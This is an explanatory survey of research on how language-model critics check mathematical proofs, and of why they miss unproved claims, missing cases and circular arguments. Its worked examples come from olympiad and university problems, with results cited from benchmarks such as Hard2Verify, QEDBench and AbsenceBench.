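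Each model caught some errors in solutions to problems it had itself got wrong, so a critic can find some mistakes even when it can't solve the problem. It is harder to say how much solving ability matters, because models that solve more problems often also reason for longer before answering. A comparison between models therefore cannot easily separate mathematical ability from the habit of checking.

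### Sharing the writer's weaknesses

A model that makes a mistake may also be likely to accept it when checking the solution. This seems true of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the three solvers in *Hard2Verify*, it caught the smallest share of errors in its own solutions. It also accepted a larger share of its own valid steps (92.9 percent) than of GPT-5's (85.1 percent).

But Gemini's errors were also the hardest for GPT-5 to detect, and there is no obvious reason for GPT-5 to be biased towards them, so they may just be harder to detect in general. Claude Sonnet 4's own errors were not especially hard for it to detect either.

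Zhou and colleagues found strong evidence that critics accept more wrong solutions when a stronger model wrote them. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong solutions to mathematics problems by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak solver, but only 17 percent of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The team used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the drop cannot be due to one writer having easier problems. The critic and the stronger writer are both Qwen models, which might explain part of the drop, but nearly all the critics showed the same trend.

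In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues looked for shared weaknesses across 21 models from four open families, again judging whole solutions by their final answers. They compared how critics judged their own solutions, those of other models in the same family, and those of models in other families. Better solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own family, and slightly less likely to accept those from other families.

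This looks like a bias towards familiar reasoning, but it could also arise because stronger models make errors that are harder to catch. When a model judges its own work, a stronger critic is also judging a stronger writer. The same is roughly true within a family, because a strong critic's relatives tend to be strong too. Stronger critics did better across families, where all the critics judge a broad mixture of writers.

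Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' solutions were, using the cosine similarity of their text embeddings. The critic accepted more wrong answers when the solutions were more similar, even if the models came from different families. This fits the idea of shared weaknesses better than the first result does. But the correlation doesn't control for the writer's strength, and two strong models may write alike because both are strong.

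A model might also find few of its own errors because some models already check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96 percent of Qwen3's outputs and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2 percent of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already checked its work, any error left in the solution is one it missed, and it may well miss it again on a second check.

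Gonzalez and colleagues partly separated family from strength. Their regression on the *QEDBench* grades controlled for the experts' ratings of each proof and each judge's general strictness. The remaining preference for the judge's own family was between −0.014 and +0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1, so general favouritism is too small to explain the inflated grades. A blind spot for particular errors is harder to rule out, because about two thirds of the proofs were sound, and averaging over them would shrink an effect confined to flawed proofs.

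### Reading without re-deriving

A critic might also accept a flawed step because the step sounds plausible and the critic doesn't check it further. Zhou and colleagues found some support for this. Weak solvers often contradicted themselves or made other obvious errors. Stronger solvers did so less, and when they overlooked a case early on, the rest of the solution tended to be consistent with the mistake. Critics caught fewer errors as these obvious signs became less common. But the remaining errors may also take more mathematical ability to find, so the trend doesn't show whether critics missed them because they didn't check the steps or because they lacked that ability.

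Formatting also has some effect. In *QEDBench*, the verdicts of Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick correlated weakly with how densely a proof used LaTeX (0.17 and 0.16), while GPT-5.2 Pro's showed no correlation. Formatting can therefore account for only a small part of the leniency.

Critics often work out their own answers rather than just reading the solution. Naik and colleagues examined flawed proofs that GPT-OSS-120B had accepted and found two common failures. In one, the model repeated the proof's bad argument and declared it valid. In the other, it supplied a missing argument itself and then accepted the proof as though the proof had contained it. The second failure involves a good deal of reasoning, which the model uses to rescue the proof.

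Naik and colleagues then tested whether GPT-OSS-120B could not find such errors or merely did not look for them. They took 140 flawed olympiad proofs and had GPT-5 Mini describe the error in each, using a correct proof and a marking scheme. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, then repeatedly rewrote a set of general instructions for the critic, aiming for at least one to lead it to the right error in each proof. With the final 12 instructions, the critic found the right error in 137 of the 140 proofs. No single instruction was enough, and even with the strictest of the 12, the critic found only 108 of the errors.

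This is the best evidence that many misses come from how the model checks a proof, since the model stayed the same. But the result probably overstates what the model can do, because the agent tuned the instructions on the same 140 proofs, and 12 attempts give a critic 12 chances to name the right error. Some of the instructions also made the model reject up to 37.3 percent of sound proofs. The researchers checked only 15 of GPT-5 Mini's error descriptions by hand.

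Results for other models were mixed. With the same instructions, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B reported errors in 137 of the proofs, but Qwen3.5-35B reported them in only 90. For both, about 85 percent of the reported errors matched the descriptions. Qwen3.5-35B may lack some of the necessary ability or need different instructions.

### Why the default is to accept

A critic that misses an error can still reject the step if it rejects everything it has not confirmed, and instructions can push it in that direction. When Naik and colleagues used a prompt that required strict checking of every step, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs, but they also rejected many sound ones. The balance between misses and false alarms therefore depends partly on the critic's instructions.

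Not every strict instruction has this effect. Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a rubric that penalised using advanced theorems without deriving them, but its correlation with the experts' grades barely changed (0.67 with the rubric, 0.69 without). Judges asked for a plain pass or fail were still lenient too. These changes altered what counted as a good proof or how the grade was reported, whereas Naik and colleagues' prompt changed how the critic worked through the proof.

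The leniency is also partly systematic. *Beyond Consensus* found that an ordinary vote among several judges did not fix their low rate of rejecting wrong outputs. A vote can cancel out mistakes that judges make independently, but not a tendency that most of them share.

Training data may explain why PRMs accept so many flawed steps. Most of the labelled steps in PRM800K are correct, so a PRM trained on it will usually be right to accept a step when it has no other evidence. A general-purpose language model used as a critic may never have trained on such labels, and none of these experiments shows which stage of training makes it lenient.

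## Why do critics pass claims that were never proved?

Suppose a problem asks for a proof that $x + \frac{1}{x} \ge 2$ for every positive number $x$. Multiplying by $x$ and moving everything to one side turns the claim into $(x-1)^2 \ge 0$, which holds because squares are never negative. But there are four common ways for a solution to reach the conclusion without proving it.

A solver can state that $x + \frac{1}{x}$ never falls below 2 without proving it. They can test only $x = 1, 2, 3$, get 2, 2.5 and about 3.3, and conclude that the inequality holds in general. They can also apply a theorem without checking its conditions. The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means (AM–GM), for example, gives the result immediately, but it doesn't cover negative numbers, and at $x = -1$ the sum is $-2$. Or they can write that the sum is "clearly" smallest at $x = 1$ without giving an argument.

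The conclusion is true in all four versions, so a critic will find nothing false in it, however thoroughly it checks. A generally lenient critic is more likely to miss the lack of proof, but a strict one will miss it too if it only looks for false statements.

### Truth and support

A critic that checks whether each step is true will accept all four versions. A critic that checks whether each step follows from what comes before should reject the bare statement, the three trial values and the "clearly". (The AM–GM version is more forgivable, since the problem says that $x$ is positive.)

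A claim follows, in the useful sense, if the argument on the page, together with what the reader already knows, is enough to establish it. A purely logical test would be too weak because every theorem follows from the axioms of mathematics, so even a solution that reads "the statement holds" would pass.

A critic that tests only whether claims are true will pass true claims that were never proved, however much mathematics it knows. If nine in ten unproved claims were true, a critic that could always tell true from false would catch only one in ten. Its catch rate would fall further as solvers improved and guessed right more often.

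Process reward models (PRMs) that estimate the chance of reaching the right final answer are prone by design to pass unproved claims. A correct guess at the key fact raises that chance, so it earns a high score with or without a proof.

Sometimes the critic's instructions are partly to blame. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit and colleagues told their annotators to accept a step only if its conclusions followed from the problem and from earlier correct steps. If a step cited a theorem, the annotators had to confirm that the theorem's assumptions held and that the solution applied it correctly. The critics' prompt was less strict, defining a correct step as one whose content is correct and "logically consistent" with the problem and the earlier steps. Consistency is weaker than support. For example, $x = 3$ is consistent with $x^2 = 9$ but doesn't follow from it, because $x$ could be $-3$. A critic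 that followed this prompt exactly would accept a true claim with no argument behind it, and the benchmark would count that as a missed error.

It is unclear how many misses this explains. GPT-5 caught more than three quarters of the flawed steps with the same prompt, so either most of those steps had other faults or GPT-5 applied a stricter standard than the prompt required.

### When one point stands in for all of them

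Pandit and colleagues give an example from the 2023 IMO Shortlist, the pool of candidate problems for the International Mathematical Olympiad. In its solution to problem A6, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two polynomials were equal at one point, then treated them as identical, meaning equal for every value of the variable. Identical polynomials must have the same coefficients, but the annotators objected that the equality "holds only at one point", so the coefficients need not match. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model of 2025, accepted the step, and its critique did not mention the jump from one point to all of them.

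Two polynomials that agree at $x = 1$ can have different coefficients. For example, $x$ and $x^2$ both equal 1 at $x = 1$, but the coefficient of $x$ is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. Anyone who matched coefficients because the two agree at $x = 1$ would conclude that $1 = 0$. A polynomial's value at $x = 1$ is the sum of its coefficients, so agreement there shows only that the two sums are equal.

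A few instances can prove a general claim if a theorem establishes how many are enough. For example, two polynomials of degree at most $n$ are identical if they agree at $n + 1$ different points, because their difference also has degree at most $n$, and a polynomial of degree at most $n$ that isn't zero everywhere has at most $n$ roots. For $x$ and $x^2$, agreement at three points would be enough, but they agree only at 0 and 1.

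The step in A6 probably looked sound because its parts are familiar. The equation was true at the point in question, and comparing coefficients is a standard method. To find the flaw, a critic has to check whether the solution had shown that the method applied.

Pandit and colleagues describe a similar miss on problem A1 from the 2024 shortlist, where Claude Sonnet 4 relied on Weyl's equidistribution theorem. Under this theorem, the fractional parts of the multiples of an irrational number spread evenly between 0 and 1. Anyone using it in a proof still has to specify which multiple they pick and how close it must come to the target. The annotators found that Claude Sonnet 4 specified neither and also left out a case, but Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step.

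Two examples cannot show how common the problem is, but in this critic's verdicts on several olympiad-level problems, the team found that it repeatedly accepted partial or poorly supported claims. Overall, the critic accepted 97.0 percent of valid steps and caught 36.5 percent of flawed ones.

Solvers also neglect conditions in university mathematics. In the *QEDBench* proofs, Gonzalez and colleagues found one solution that assumed a graph was finite so that an induction would end, and another that ignored a requirement that the graph be connected. Proofs in analysis often looked sound but confused pointwise and uniform convergence. Many theorems require uniform convergence, so a step with this error can be invalid even if it quotes its theorem correctly.

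### How much unproved reasoning gets through?

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had eleven models attempt each of the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad four times. Experts graded the solutions and recorded the first error or inadequately explained step in each. Faulty logic, a category that included unjustified leaps, was the most common failure. OpenAI's o3-mini often skipped essential steps by calling them "trivial". Models also frequently noticed a pattern in small cases and asserted without proof that it held in general.

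That habit often works when a problem only requires a number, but even a long run of examples can mislead. The formula $n^2 + n + 41$ gives a prime number for every $n$ from 0 to 39, but at $n = 40$ it gives 1,681, which is $41^2$.

The team then tried three models as graders, giving each the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a graded answer. Averaged over the eleven solvers, the experts awarded 4.6 points out of 42, while o4-mini awarded 9.4, Claude 3.7 17.5 and o3-mini 18.7. The worst inflation was about 22-fold, when o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5 points and the experts gave them 0.9. It graded most other solvers about as generously, so its frequent use of the word "trivial" doesn't seem to have gained its own proofs extra points.

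These graders date from early 2025 and are obsolete. They gave points for incorrect reasoning too, so unproved claims explain only part of the grade inflation.

Later that year, *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) reported more favourable results. On 90 solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro and a further set of olympiad solutions, models reliably flagged incorrect solutions, including subtly incorrect ones, but were poor at assigning partial credit.

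The two results can be reconciled. A grader that detects an unproved claim but deducts one point where an expert would deduct six gives an inflated grade, so a high grade doesn't prove that the grader overlooked the gap. A step-level critic, however, can't give partial credit. If it detects a gap but treats it as too small to matter, it accepts the step, which counts as a miss if the experts reject that step.

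Another check isolates omitted steps better. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) had to discard incomplete proofs before comparing the style of proofs by 13 models. They used GPT-OSS-120B for this, mainly because it is much cheaper to run than the strongest models. It was told to check the final answer, and then to check directly whether each step was supported by the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact.

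The researchers compared this filter with GPT-5.4 on 200 random solutions. They checked the 17 disagreements by hand and found that GPT-5.4 was right about 13. In ten of those 13, the filter had accepted a solution that omitted an important step. Most of the ten used a method that could plausibly have led to a correct proof if completed. This fits the idea that critics accept a gap when the argument is heading toward a true conclusion, although the solutions with harmless gaps may simply have been the hardest to fault.

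The cheap verifier made this mistake on 10 of the 200 solutions, but it could have made it on only a minority of them. A check of the final answer alone disagreed with GPT-5.4 on 54 solutions, presumably nearly all of them with the right answer and inadequate reasoning. If so, the cheap verifier caught roughly four in five of the inadequate arguments. The true number of misses may be higher, because the researchers looked only at disagreements and would not have seen an omission that both models overlooked.

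Another approach is to have a judge look for a single kind of flaw. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) turned inequality proofs into problems with a checkable answer, such as finding the largest constant for which an inequality holds. One judge checked the answer and four others looked for flaws in the reasoning. The "logical gap" judge looked for unjustified claims and missing transitions, and the "toy case" judge looked for general conclusions drawn from particular examples. On solutions that people had labelled, the logical gap judge was right 96 percent of the time and the toy case judge 91 percent.

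These results are much better than most critics achieve on *Hard2Verify*, but the comparison isn't fair. The judges assessed whole solutions, so they didn't have to identify the bad step. And if nearly all the solutions had gaps, a judge that always reported one would score well too. Gaps were certainly common, because when a solution had to satisfy all five judges, the accuracy of the 29 models tested fell by up to 65.5 points, and OpenAI's 2024 model o1 scored only 8.0 percent.

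### Doesn't every proof leave something out?

One could object that "unsupported" is not a real category, because no one writes out every inference and a critic that rejected every omission would reject every proof. Proofs for specialists skip routine algebra, and even in Lean people write short commands and let the computer fill in the details.

The objection is right that no proof is literally complete, but a gap is acceptable if the reader can fill it without much trouble. Pandit and colleagues applied such a rule to what they called hand-wavy steps. When a solution used "by a similar argument" to cover a second case, annotators had to check that the earlier argument carried over, and could accept the step if it did.

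But this rule asks the annotator to fill the gap, and critics also go wrong by filling gaps, as GPT-OSS-120B did in the tests by Naik and colleagues. A writer can leave out routine work, such as repeating an argument with two letters swapped, but a writer who leaves out the idea that makes the problem hard hasn't solved it. A critic therefore needs some sense of where a problem's difficulty lies before it can decide whether an omission matters.

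Making the critic stricter about every omission would not teach it which ones matter. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, the verifier that passed ten solutions with serious omissions also rejected two valid ones because they reused a line of reasoning without spelling out the analogy.

The same work shows that demands for detail and brevity can conflict. When Petrov and colleagues told eleven models to be as concise as possible, the share of solutions that passed the filter fell by a median of 10.9 points, and by 31.7 points for GPT-5.6-Sol. The models may have made more mistakes, or left out steps that the verifier required but an expert would not have needed.

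### The same omission under two rubrics

Each *QEDBench* problem has one rubric for expert readers and one for an undergraduate course. Gonzalez and colleagues print both for a problem about graphs, which are networks of points (vertices) with lines joining some pairs.

The graph has $n$ vertices, and any set of exactly $n/2$ of them has at least $n/2 + \alpha n$ neighbours, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. There are also $k$ sets of vertices, $W_1$ to $W_k$, each with at least $(1-\alpha)n$ members. The task is to prove that some path takes its first vertex from $W_1$, its second from $W_2$, and so on.

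The natural proof keeps track of $U_i$, the vertices in $W_i$ that such a path can reach, and shows that $U_i$ never has fewer than $n/2$ members. If this holds for $U_i$, then $U_i$ has at least $n/2 + \alpha n$ neighbours. At most $n$ vertices exist in total, so the neighbours must overlap with $W_{i+1}$:

$$|U_{i+1}| \ge \left(\tfrac{n}{2} + \alpha n\right) + (1-\alpha)n - n = \tfrac{n}{2}$$

For the argument to start, $W_1$ must have at least $n/2$ members, which requires $\alpha \le 1/2$. This is easy to show because no set can have more than $n$ neighbours. A proof that never mentions this condition can still pass under the expert rubric, with a score of 0.9. Under the course rubric, an equally sound proof that assumes essentially the same condition without saying where it comes from fails with 0.75.

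The rubrics agree on another omission. The assumption about neighbours covers sets of exactly $n/2$ vertices, but $U_i$ may be larger, so a complete proof picks $n/2$ vertices from $U_i$ and applies the assumption to those. Both rubrics give 0.9 if the writer skips this step but shows awareness of it elsewhere, and 0.75 if the writer seems not to have noticed it. The grader therefore has to judge what the writer understood, which is difficult with a student and harder with a language model.

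Gonzalez and colleagues compared rubrics and found that GPT-5.2 Pro's agreement with experts barely changed. They concluded that it largely applies its own standard of rigour whatever the rubric says. This may be too strong, because if the rubrics for other problems are as similar as these two, a judge that followed them faithfully would also change few of its grades. Grades did fall slightly under the course rubric. For example, the average for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs fell from 0.957 to 0.926.

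The human experts used only the expert rubric, but they sometimes went well beyond it. They routinely took off 0.5 to 0.75 points when a solution used an advanced theorem to skip the central derivation. They seem to have cared less about how much a proof left out than about whether it left out the reasoning the problem was meant to test.

### Objecting that a step cannot be checked

A critic that can only answer "correct" or "incorrect" has no good verdict for a true claim stated without proof, because "incorrect" suggests that the claim is false and "correct" hides the missing proof.

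*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lets critics raise a separate objection, called obscurity, when nobody can verify an answer with reasonable effort because something critical is missing, unexplained or too vague. The critic must point to the specific gap, such as a major claim with no justification or an undefined symbol, but does not have to show that anything is false. The prompt also includes the verdict "insufficient" for answers that are partly right but meaningfully incomplete. This verdict suits a clearly stated but unproved claim better than "obscure" does.

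After an objection, the model that wrote the answer can defend it in a short debate. Other models then rule on the objection, and if they disagree, people decide. If the defender supplies the missing justification during the debate, the critic wins, because the original answer lacked it. This rule addresses the problem of critics that fill gaps themselves, since a gap still counts as an error when it can be filled. Objections only to notation or presentation fail, which discourages critics from objecting to every skipped line.

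The method's overall results are encouraging, with GPT-5.4, which the researchers used as a stand-in for the truth, agreeing with 88 to 96 percent of each of the eight models' verdicts. But these figures combine every kind of verdict, including the many cases in which a critic accepted a correct answer, so they are weak evidence of how well critics judge missing support. The scoring also counts a successful obscurity objection the same as a proven error.

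The definition also depends on who is checking. "Reasonable effort" differs for a specialist, a student and a small language model, and a weak critic could honestly report that it cannot verify a step any expert would accept. Marro and colleagues accept this, and define a good answer relative to particular critics, a particular judge and a fixed budget for checking. Anyone using such a critic must therefore decide whose effort counts. If people are going to rely on the proof, the budget should reflect the effort they can reasonably make, even when a stronger model could fill the gap in seconds.

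## Why are missing cases hard for a critic to notice?

A missing case is harder for a critic to notice than an unproved claim because it leaves no line in the proof to question. Every line can be valid and the proof can still fail, because the lines together deal with only some of the cases the claim covers.

### What a case analysis has to cover

Suppose a claim says that everything in some collection $D$ has a certain property. A proof by cases picks smaller collections $C_1, \dots, C_k$ and proves the property for the members of each. This establishes the claim only if

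$$D \subseteq C_1 \cup C_2 \cup \dots \cup C_k$$

so that every member of $D$ falls under at least one case. The cases may overlap. We call this the coverage condition.

Informal proofs by cases often don't state that the cases cover every possibility, but formal logic treats this coverage condition as a separate ingredient. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), the rule for deriving $q$ from two cases requires the coverage condition "$p_1$ or $p_2$", a proof that $p_1$ implies $q$, and a proof that $p_2$ implies $q$.

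Now take the claim that every square leaves remainder 0 or 1 on division by 4, with this proof:

1. If $n$ is even, then $n = 2k$ and $n^2 = 4k^2$, which leaves remainder 0.
2. If $n = 4k+1$, then $n^2 = 4(4k^2+2k)+1$, which leaves remainder 1.
3. So every square leaves remainder 0 or 1.

Lines 1 and 2 are correct, and line 3 is true. But neither case covers numbers of the form $4k+3$, such as 3, 7 and 11. One more line would repair the proof, since $(4k+3)^2 = 4(4k^2+6k+2)+1$.

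The gap matters even though the claim about squares is true, because the same argument would "prove" a false claim about cubes. Even cubes leave remainder 0 when divided by 4 and $(4k+1)^3$ leaves remainder 1, so the same two cases would suggest that every cube leaves 0 or 1, but $3^3 = 27$ leaves 3.

### Which step is wrong?

A step-level critic has to attach an error to a step, and in the proof about squares it is not obvious which step to choose. Line 3 is the natural choice, because it draws a conclusion about all $n$ from cases that cover only three quarters of them. Line 2 could also be flagged, because the missing case should have come after it. A critic that checks only whether each line is true will flag none of them.

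Small changes of wording can change which line contains the error, even though the mathematical gap stays the same. If the proof opened with "every $n$ is either even or of the form $4k+1$", the error would clearly be in that opening line, which is false. If line 2 began "if $n$ is odd, then $n = 4k+1$", the error would be in line 2.

On the first-error task, a critic that notices $4k+3$ is missing and blames line 2 has found the error, but it still scores a miss if the annotators chose line 3. Omissions may be one reason the *ProcessBench* annotators so often disagreed about an error's location, but this is a guess because the dataset doesn't record types of error.

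Judging every step raises a different problem under Pandit and colleagues' strict rule about carried-over mistakes. Suppose a proof opens with an incomplete list of cases, continues with eight lines of sound algebra for even $n$, and then states its conclusion. The algebra holds whether or not the list is complete, so on a careful reading only the opening line and the conclusion are flawed. An annotator who thinks every line depends on the list would mark all ten wrong, so eight labels can change with how the annotator judges one omission.

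### The missing branch in problem A1

The solution to problem A1 of the 2024 IMO Shortlist, whose vague use of Weyl's theorem came up in the previous section, also leaves out a case. The problem asks for every real number $\alpha$ such that, for each positive integer $n$, the sum

$$\lfloor \alpha \rfloor + \lfloor 2\alpha \rfloor + \dots + \lfloor n\alpha \rfloor$$

is a multiple of $n$, where $\lfloor x \rfloor$ means $x$ rounded down to an integer. The answer is the even integers. Most of the work lies in ruling out everything else.

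Let $\alpha = m + \beta$, where $m$ is an integer and $0 \le \beta < 1$. Each term $\lfloor k\alpha \rfloor$ then equals $km + \lfloor k\beta \rfloor$. For $n = 2$ the sum is $3m + \lfloor 2\beta \rfloor$, which must be even, so $\beta < \frac12$ when $m$ is even and $\beta \ge \frac12$ when $m$ is odd. For $n = 3$ the sum is $6m + \lfloor 2\beta \rfloor + \lfloor 3\beta \rfloor$, which must be divisible by 3. This leaves two cases: $m$ even with $0 \le \beta < \frac13$, and $m$ odd with $\frac23 \le \beta < 1$.

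Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that if $\alpha$ is not an even integer, then $m$ is odd and $\beta$ is at least $\frac23$. The critic, Seed-OSS-36B, accepted this step, but Pandit and colleagues' annotators objected that it "ignores the branch where m is even and 0 < β < 1/3". For example, $\alpha = 0.1$ belongs to that branch. It satisfies the condition for every $n$ up to 9, because all the terms are zero, but fails at $n = 10$, where the sum is 1. The correct answer excludes 0.1, but the proof gives no reason to.

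This omission should be easier to catch than the one in the proof about squares, because the solution stated its incomplete list as a fact, and trying $\alpha = 0.1$ would have shown that the statement is false. The critic's error may therefore come as much from not testing a written claim as from not noticing a missing case.

### Missing conditions

A missing condition often amounts to a missing case, as with the unchecked division by $x$ in the first section. Song and colleagues make the same connection. They say that when a problem lacks a condition the standard method needs, the solver has to split into cases or investigate further, and goes wrong by carrying on as usual. In their test, proprietary models scored 61.6 on missing prerequisites and people scored 81.6.

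The phrase "without loss of generality" can also hide a missing case. Writers use it when the cases they skip follow by symmetry. Someone trying to prove that $a^2 \ge ab$ for all positive $a$ and $b$ might assume without loss of generality that $a \ge b$ and multiply both sides by $a$. But the claim isn't symmetric, and it fails at $a = 1$, $b = 2$. One of the 12 instructions that Naik and colleagues obtained for their critic is a specific warning about uses of this phrase that omit essential cases.

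Some critics notice an omission but hardly penalise it. Gonzalez and colleagues describe judges that identify a missing assumption in a university proof but still award generous partial credit, as if grading a "bag of valid mathematical statements". Other judges never mention the omission. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 0.9, a passing grade, to a graph theory proof that left out the necessary assumption that the graph was connected, and praised the proof's structure. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports both problems in an automatic grader for olympiad proofs. A manual review of 50 solutions that the grader had graded badly found that it often mistook a fatal gap for a missing explanation. It also rewarded polished frameworks, such as coordinate systems, without checking the conditions that made them valid.

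Instructions also differ on how serious a missing case is. Petrov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge whether proofs were complete, and told it to treat a missed edge case as a small mistake if the case was easy to settle. A grader following this rule could reasonably forgive the missing $4k+3$ case, which takes one line to fix. Another of Naik and colleagues' instructions lists missing cases among the grounds for rejecting a proof.

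### Do models notice absent material?

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice missing text, though not in proofs. Each of 14 models received a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and was asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, averaged an F1 score of 71.2, while a simple program that compares the two versions would score 100.

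The models were much better at spotting additions than omissions. Three models scored about 99.5 at finding lines from *Harry Potter* inserted into the full poems. The table shows the same models' scores for finding removed lines of poetry, with and without a marker at each gap.

| Model | Lines removed | Lines removed, gaps marked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5 | 87.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.2 | 50.4 |
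| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 | 60.7 |

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text. Attention can pick out a strange line but not a deleted one, because there is no text left to attend to. Models improve when markers show where text was removed, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since showing where the gaps are would help any reader.

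These models are now obsolete, and the task differs from checking a proof. A critic's task is harder in one respect, because it has no complete copy of the proof to compare against. It is easier in another, because the critic can often work out the missing case from the problem, whereas nobody can deduce a missing line of verse. Fu and colleagues warn that their test does not cover omitted reasoning steps.

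*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 500 pairs of medical notes based on consultation transcripts. One note in each pair was clean, and the other had a single fact removed, added or altered. A judge read the transcript and scored one note at a time. Across eight judge designs, the rate at which the flawed note scored below the clean one was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 for removed ones, where 0.5 is chance. Two of the designs showed the same pattern when rerun with a Gemini model.

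Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught roughly a quarter to a third of omissions and about the same share of other errors. If that holds more widely, people miss most omissions, but they miss other errors about as often.

The judges in the main eight-design experiment answered without reasoning first, while a good critic of proofs usually reasons at length. This difference may help explain why the frontier judges tested by Shabadi and colleagues in September 2026 were good at catching deleted cases. The medical results therefore apply more to fast, low-compute judges than to the best current critics.

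### Listing the cases first

If a critic struggles with the open question "is anything missing?", one remedy is to ask it about specific cases instead. Before reading the proof about squares, the critic would list the possible remainders when $n$ is divided by 4, which are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and then look for the line that covers each. Line 1 covers 0 and 2, line 2 covers 1, and no line covers 3.

Fox and colleagues found that listing the facts in a transcript and then checking the medical note for each one helped detect omissions. Rewording the instructions, taking votes and automatically optimising the prompt had not produced usable detection. The two-stage pipeline flagged 24.6 percent of the notes with omissions and 2.7 percent of the clean ones. A single prompt that carried out both stages flagged 36.9 and 6.2 percent, respectively. Without room to reason, the judge using that single prompt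 scored only 0.549 on removed facts, close to chance.

Even the better method missed nearly two thirds of the omissions. Both methods failed when the removed fact was restated elsewhere in the note. A critic might miss an unproved case in the same way if the proof's introduction mentions it.

The critic should list what a proof must cover, but the proof can divide it into different cases. A proof that splits $n$ into even and odd is complete with only two cases, since $(2k+1)^2 = 4(k^2+k)+1$. A critic that demanded a separate paragraph for each of the four remainders would reject it. A critic that takes its list from a reference solution risks the same mistake. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) reports a similar problem with news summaries, which can also be good in many different ways. Showing a judge the source article made its complaints more precise, but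 adding a correct reference summary removed 82 percent of that gain.

Naik and colleagues' "Proof Repair" instruction, which needs no list, tells the critic to try to repair the proof and to reject it if it needs specific changes, such as an extra case. With this prompt, GPT-OSS-120B reported an incomplete case analysis in a proof that it had earlier accepted after filling the gap itself. The model tends to fill gaps, and the instruction makes each gap it fills count as evidence against the proof.

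### When the list is hard to make

A critic may overlook a missing case because its own list of cases is incomplete. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, gave models 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 score of 0.77 when it judged the words one at a time, but 0.48 when it had to list all the words that fit. For GPT-5.1, reasoning before answering reduced the gap between judging and listing from 0.26 to 0.01. The remainders on division by 4 also follow from a simple rule, so a critic that reasons should list them reliably.

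What happens without such a rule is less clear, for example in a geometry problem where the cases depend on how the points can be arranged. The nearest evidence comes from another of Chen and colleagues' experiments, in which models wrote tests for computer programs from prose descriptions. Reasoning narrowed the gap between judging and writing for a Claude Opus model but did not help GPT-5.1. Having a second model review the list may not help much either. In Chen and colleagues' review experiment, the rate at which models detected wrongly included items was 30 points higher than their false alarm rate. For omitted items, the difference was only 9 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

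Many claims also cover infinitely many things, so a critic cannot check every instance. It needs a finite set of cases and a reason why they cover everything. For the squares, the reason is that dividing a whole number by 4 leaves a remainder of 0, 1, 2 or 3. In a proof by induction, the starting cases and the step must together reach every number. A step from $n$ to $n+2$ that starts at $n = 1$ reaches only the odd numbers, even if the step is correct.

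Sometimes the hardest part of proving a theorem is showing that the cases cover every possibility. The 1976 proof that four colours are enough for any map relies on a list of well over a thousand configurations, and a large part of the work was to show that every possible counterexample must contain one of them. A critic could not write down that list before reading the proof, so it would have to check the argument that the list is complete, as it would any other step.

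## Can critics tell when an argument assumes what it sets out to prove?

An argument can cover every case and still prove nothing if it relies on its own conclusion. A critic can check for this by drawing an arrow from each statement to the statements it relies on. If the arrows form a loop, the argument is circular. When the loop includes the claim to be proved, the fallacy is called begging the question.

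Calculus has a standard example. A problem asks for the limit of $\frac{\sin x}{x}$ as $x$ approaches 0, and a solution uses L'Hôpital's rule, which replaces the limit of a fraction by the limit of the derivatives of its top and bottom:

1. Both $\sin x$ and $x$ approach 0, so L'Hôpital's rule applies.
2. The derivative of $\sin x$ is $\cos x$, and the derivative of $x$ is 1.
3. So the limit equals the limit of $\frac{\cos x}{1}$, which is 1.

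Every line is true, and so is the answer. The trouble lies in how we know the derivative of sine. The usual proof starts from

$$\frac{\sin(x+h)-\sin x}{h} = \sin x\cdot\frac{\cos h-1}{h} + \cos x\cdot\frac{\sin h}{h}$$

and lets $h$ approach 0. The right-hand side becomes $\cos x$ only if $\frac{\sin h}{h}$ approaches 1, which is the limit that the problem asked for. The limit relies on the derivative, and the derivative relies on the limit.

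Half of this loop lies outside the solution, in a textbook's proof of line 2. A critic that checks line 2 against standard calculus will find it correct. If the critic also checks that the conditions of L'Hôpital's rule hold, as *Hard2Verify* required its annotators to do for any cited theorem, it will still find no error.

Whether the solution is circular depends on how the reader defines sine. Someone who defines it by its power series, $x - \frac{x^3}{6} + \dots$, can differentiate it term by term without knowing the limit, so the solution is not circular. (L'Hôpital's rule then becomes unnecessary, because dividing the series by $x$ gives the limit directly.) Two experts could therefore label line 2 differently. Gonzalez and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty in their course rubrics, which forbid L'Hôpital's rule when a problem calls for an argument from the definition of a limit.

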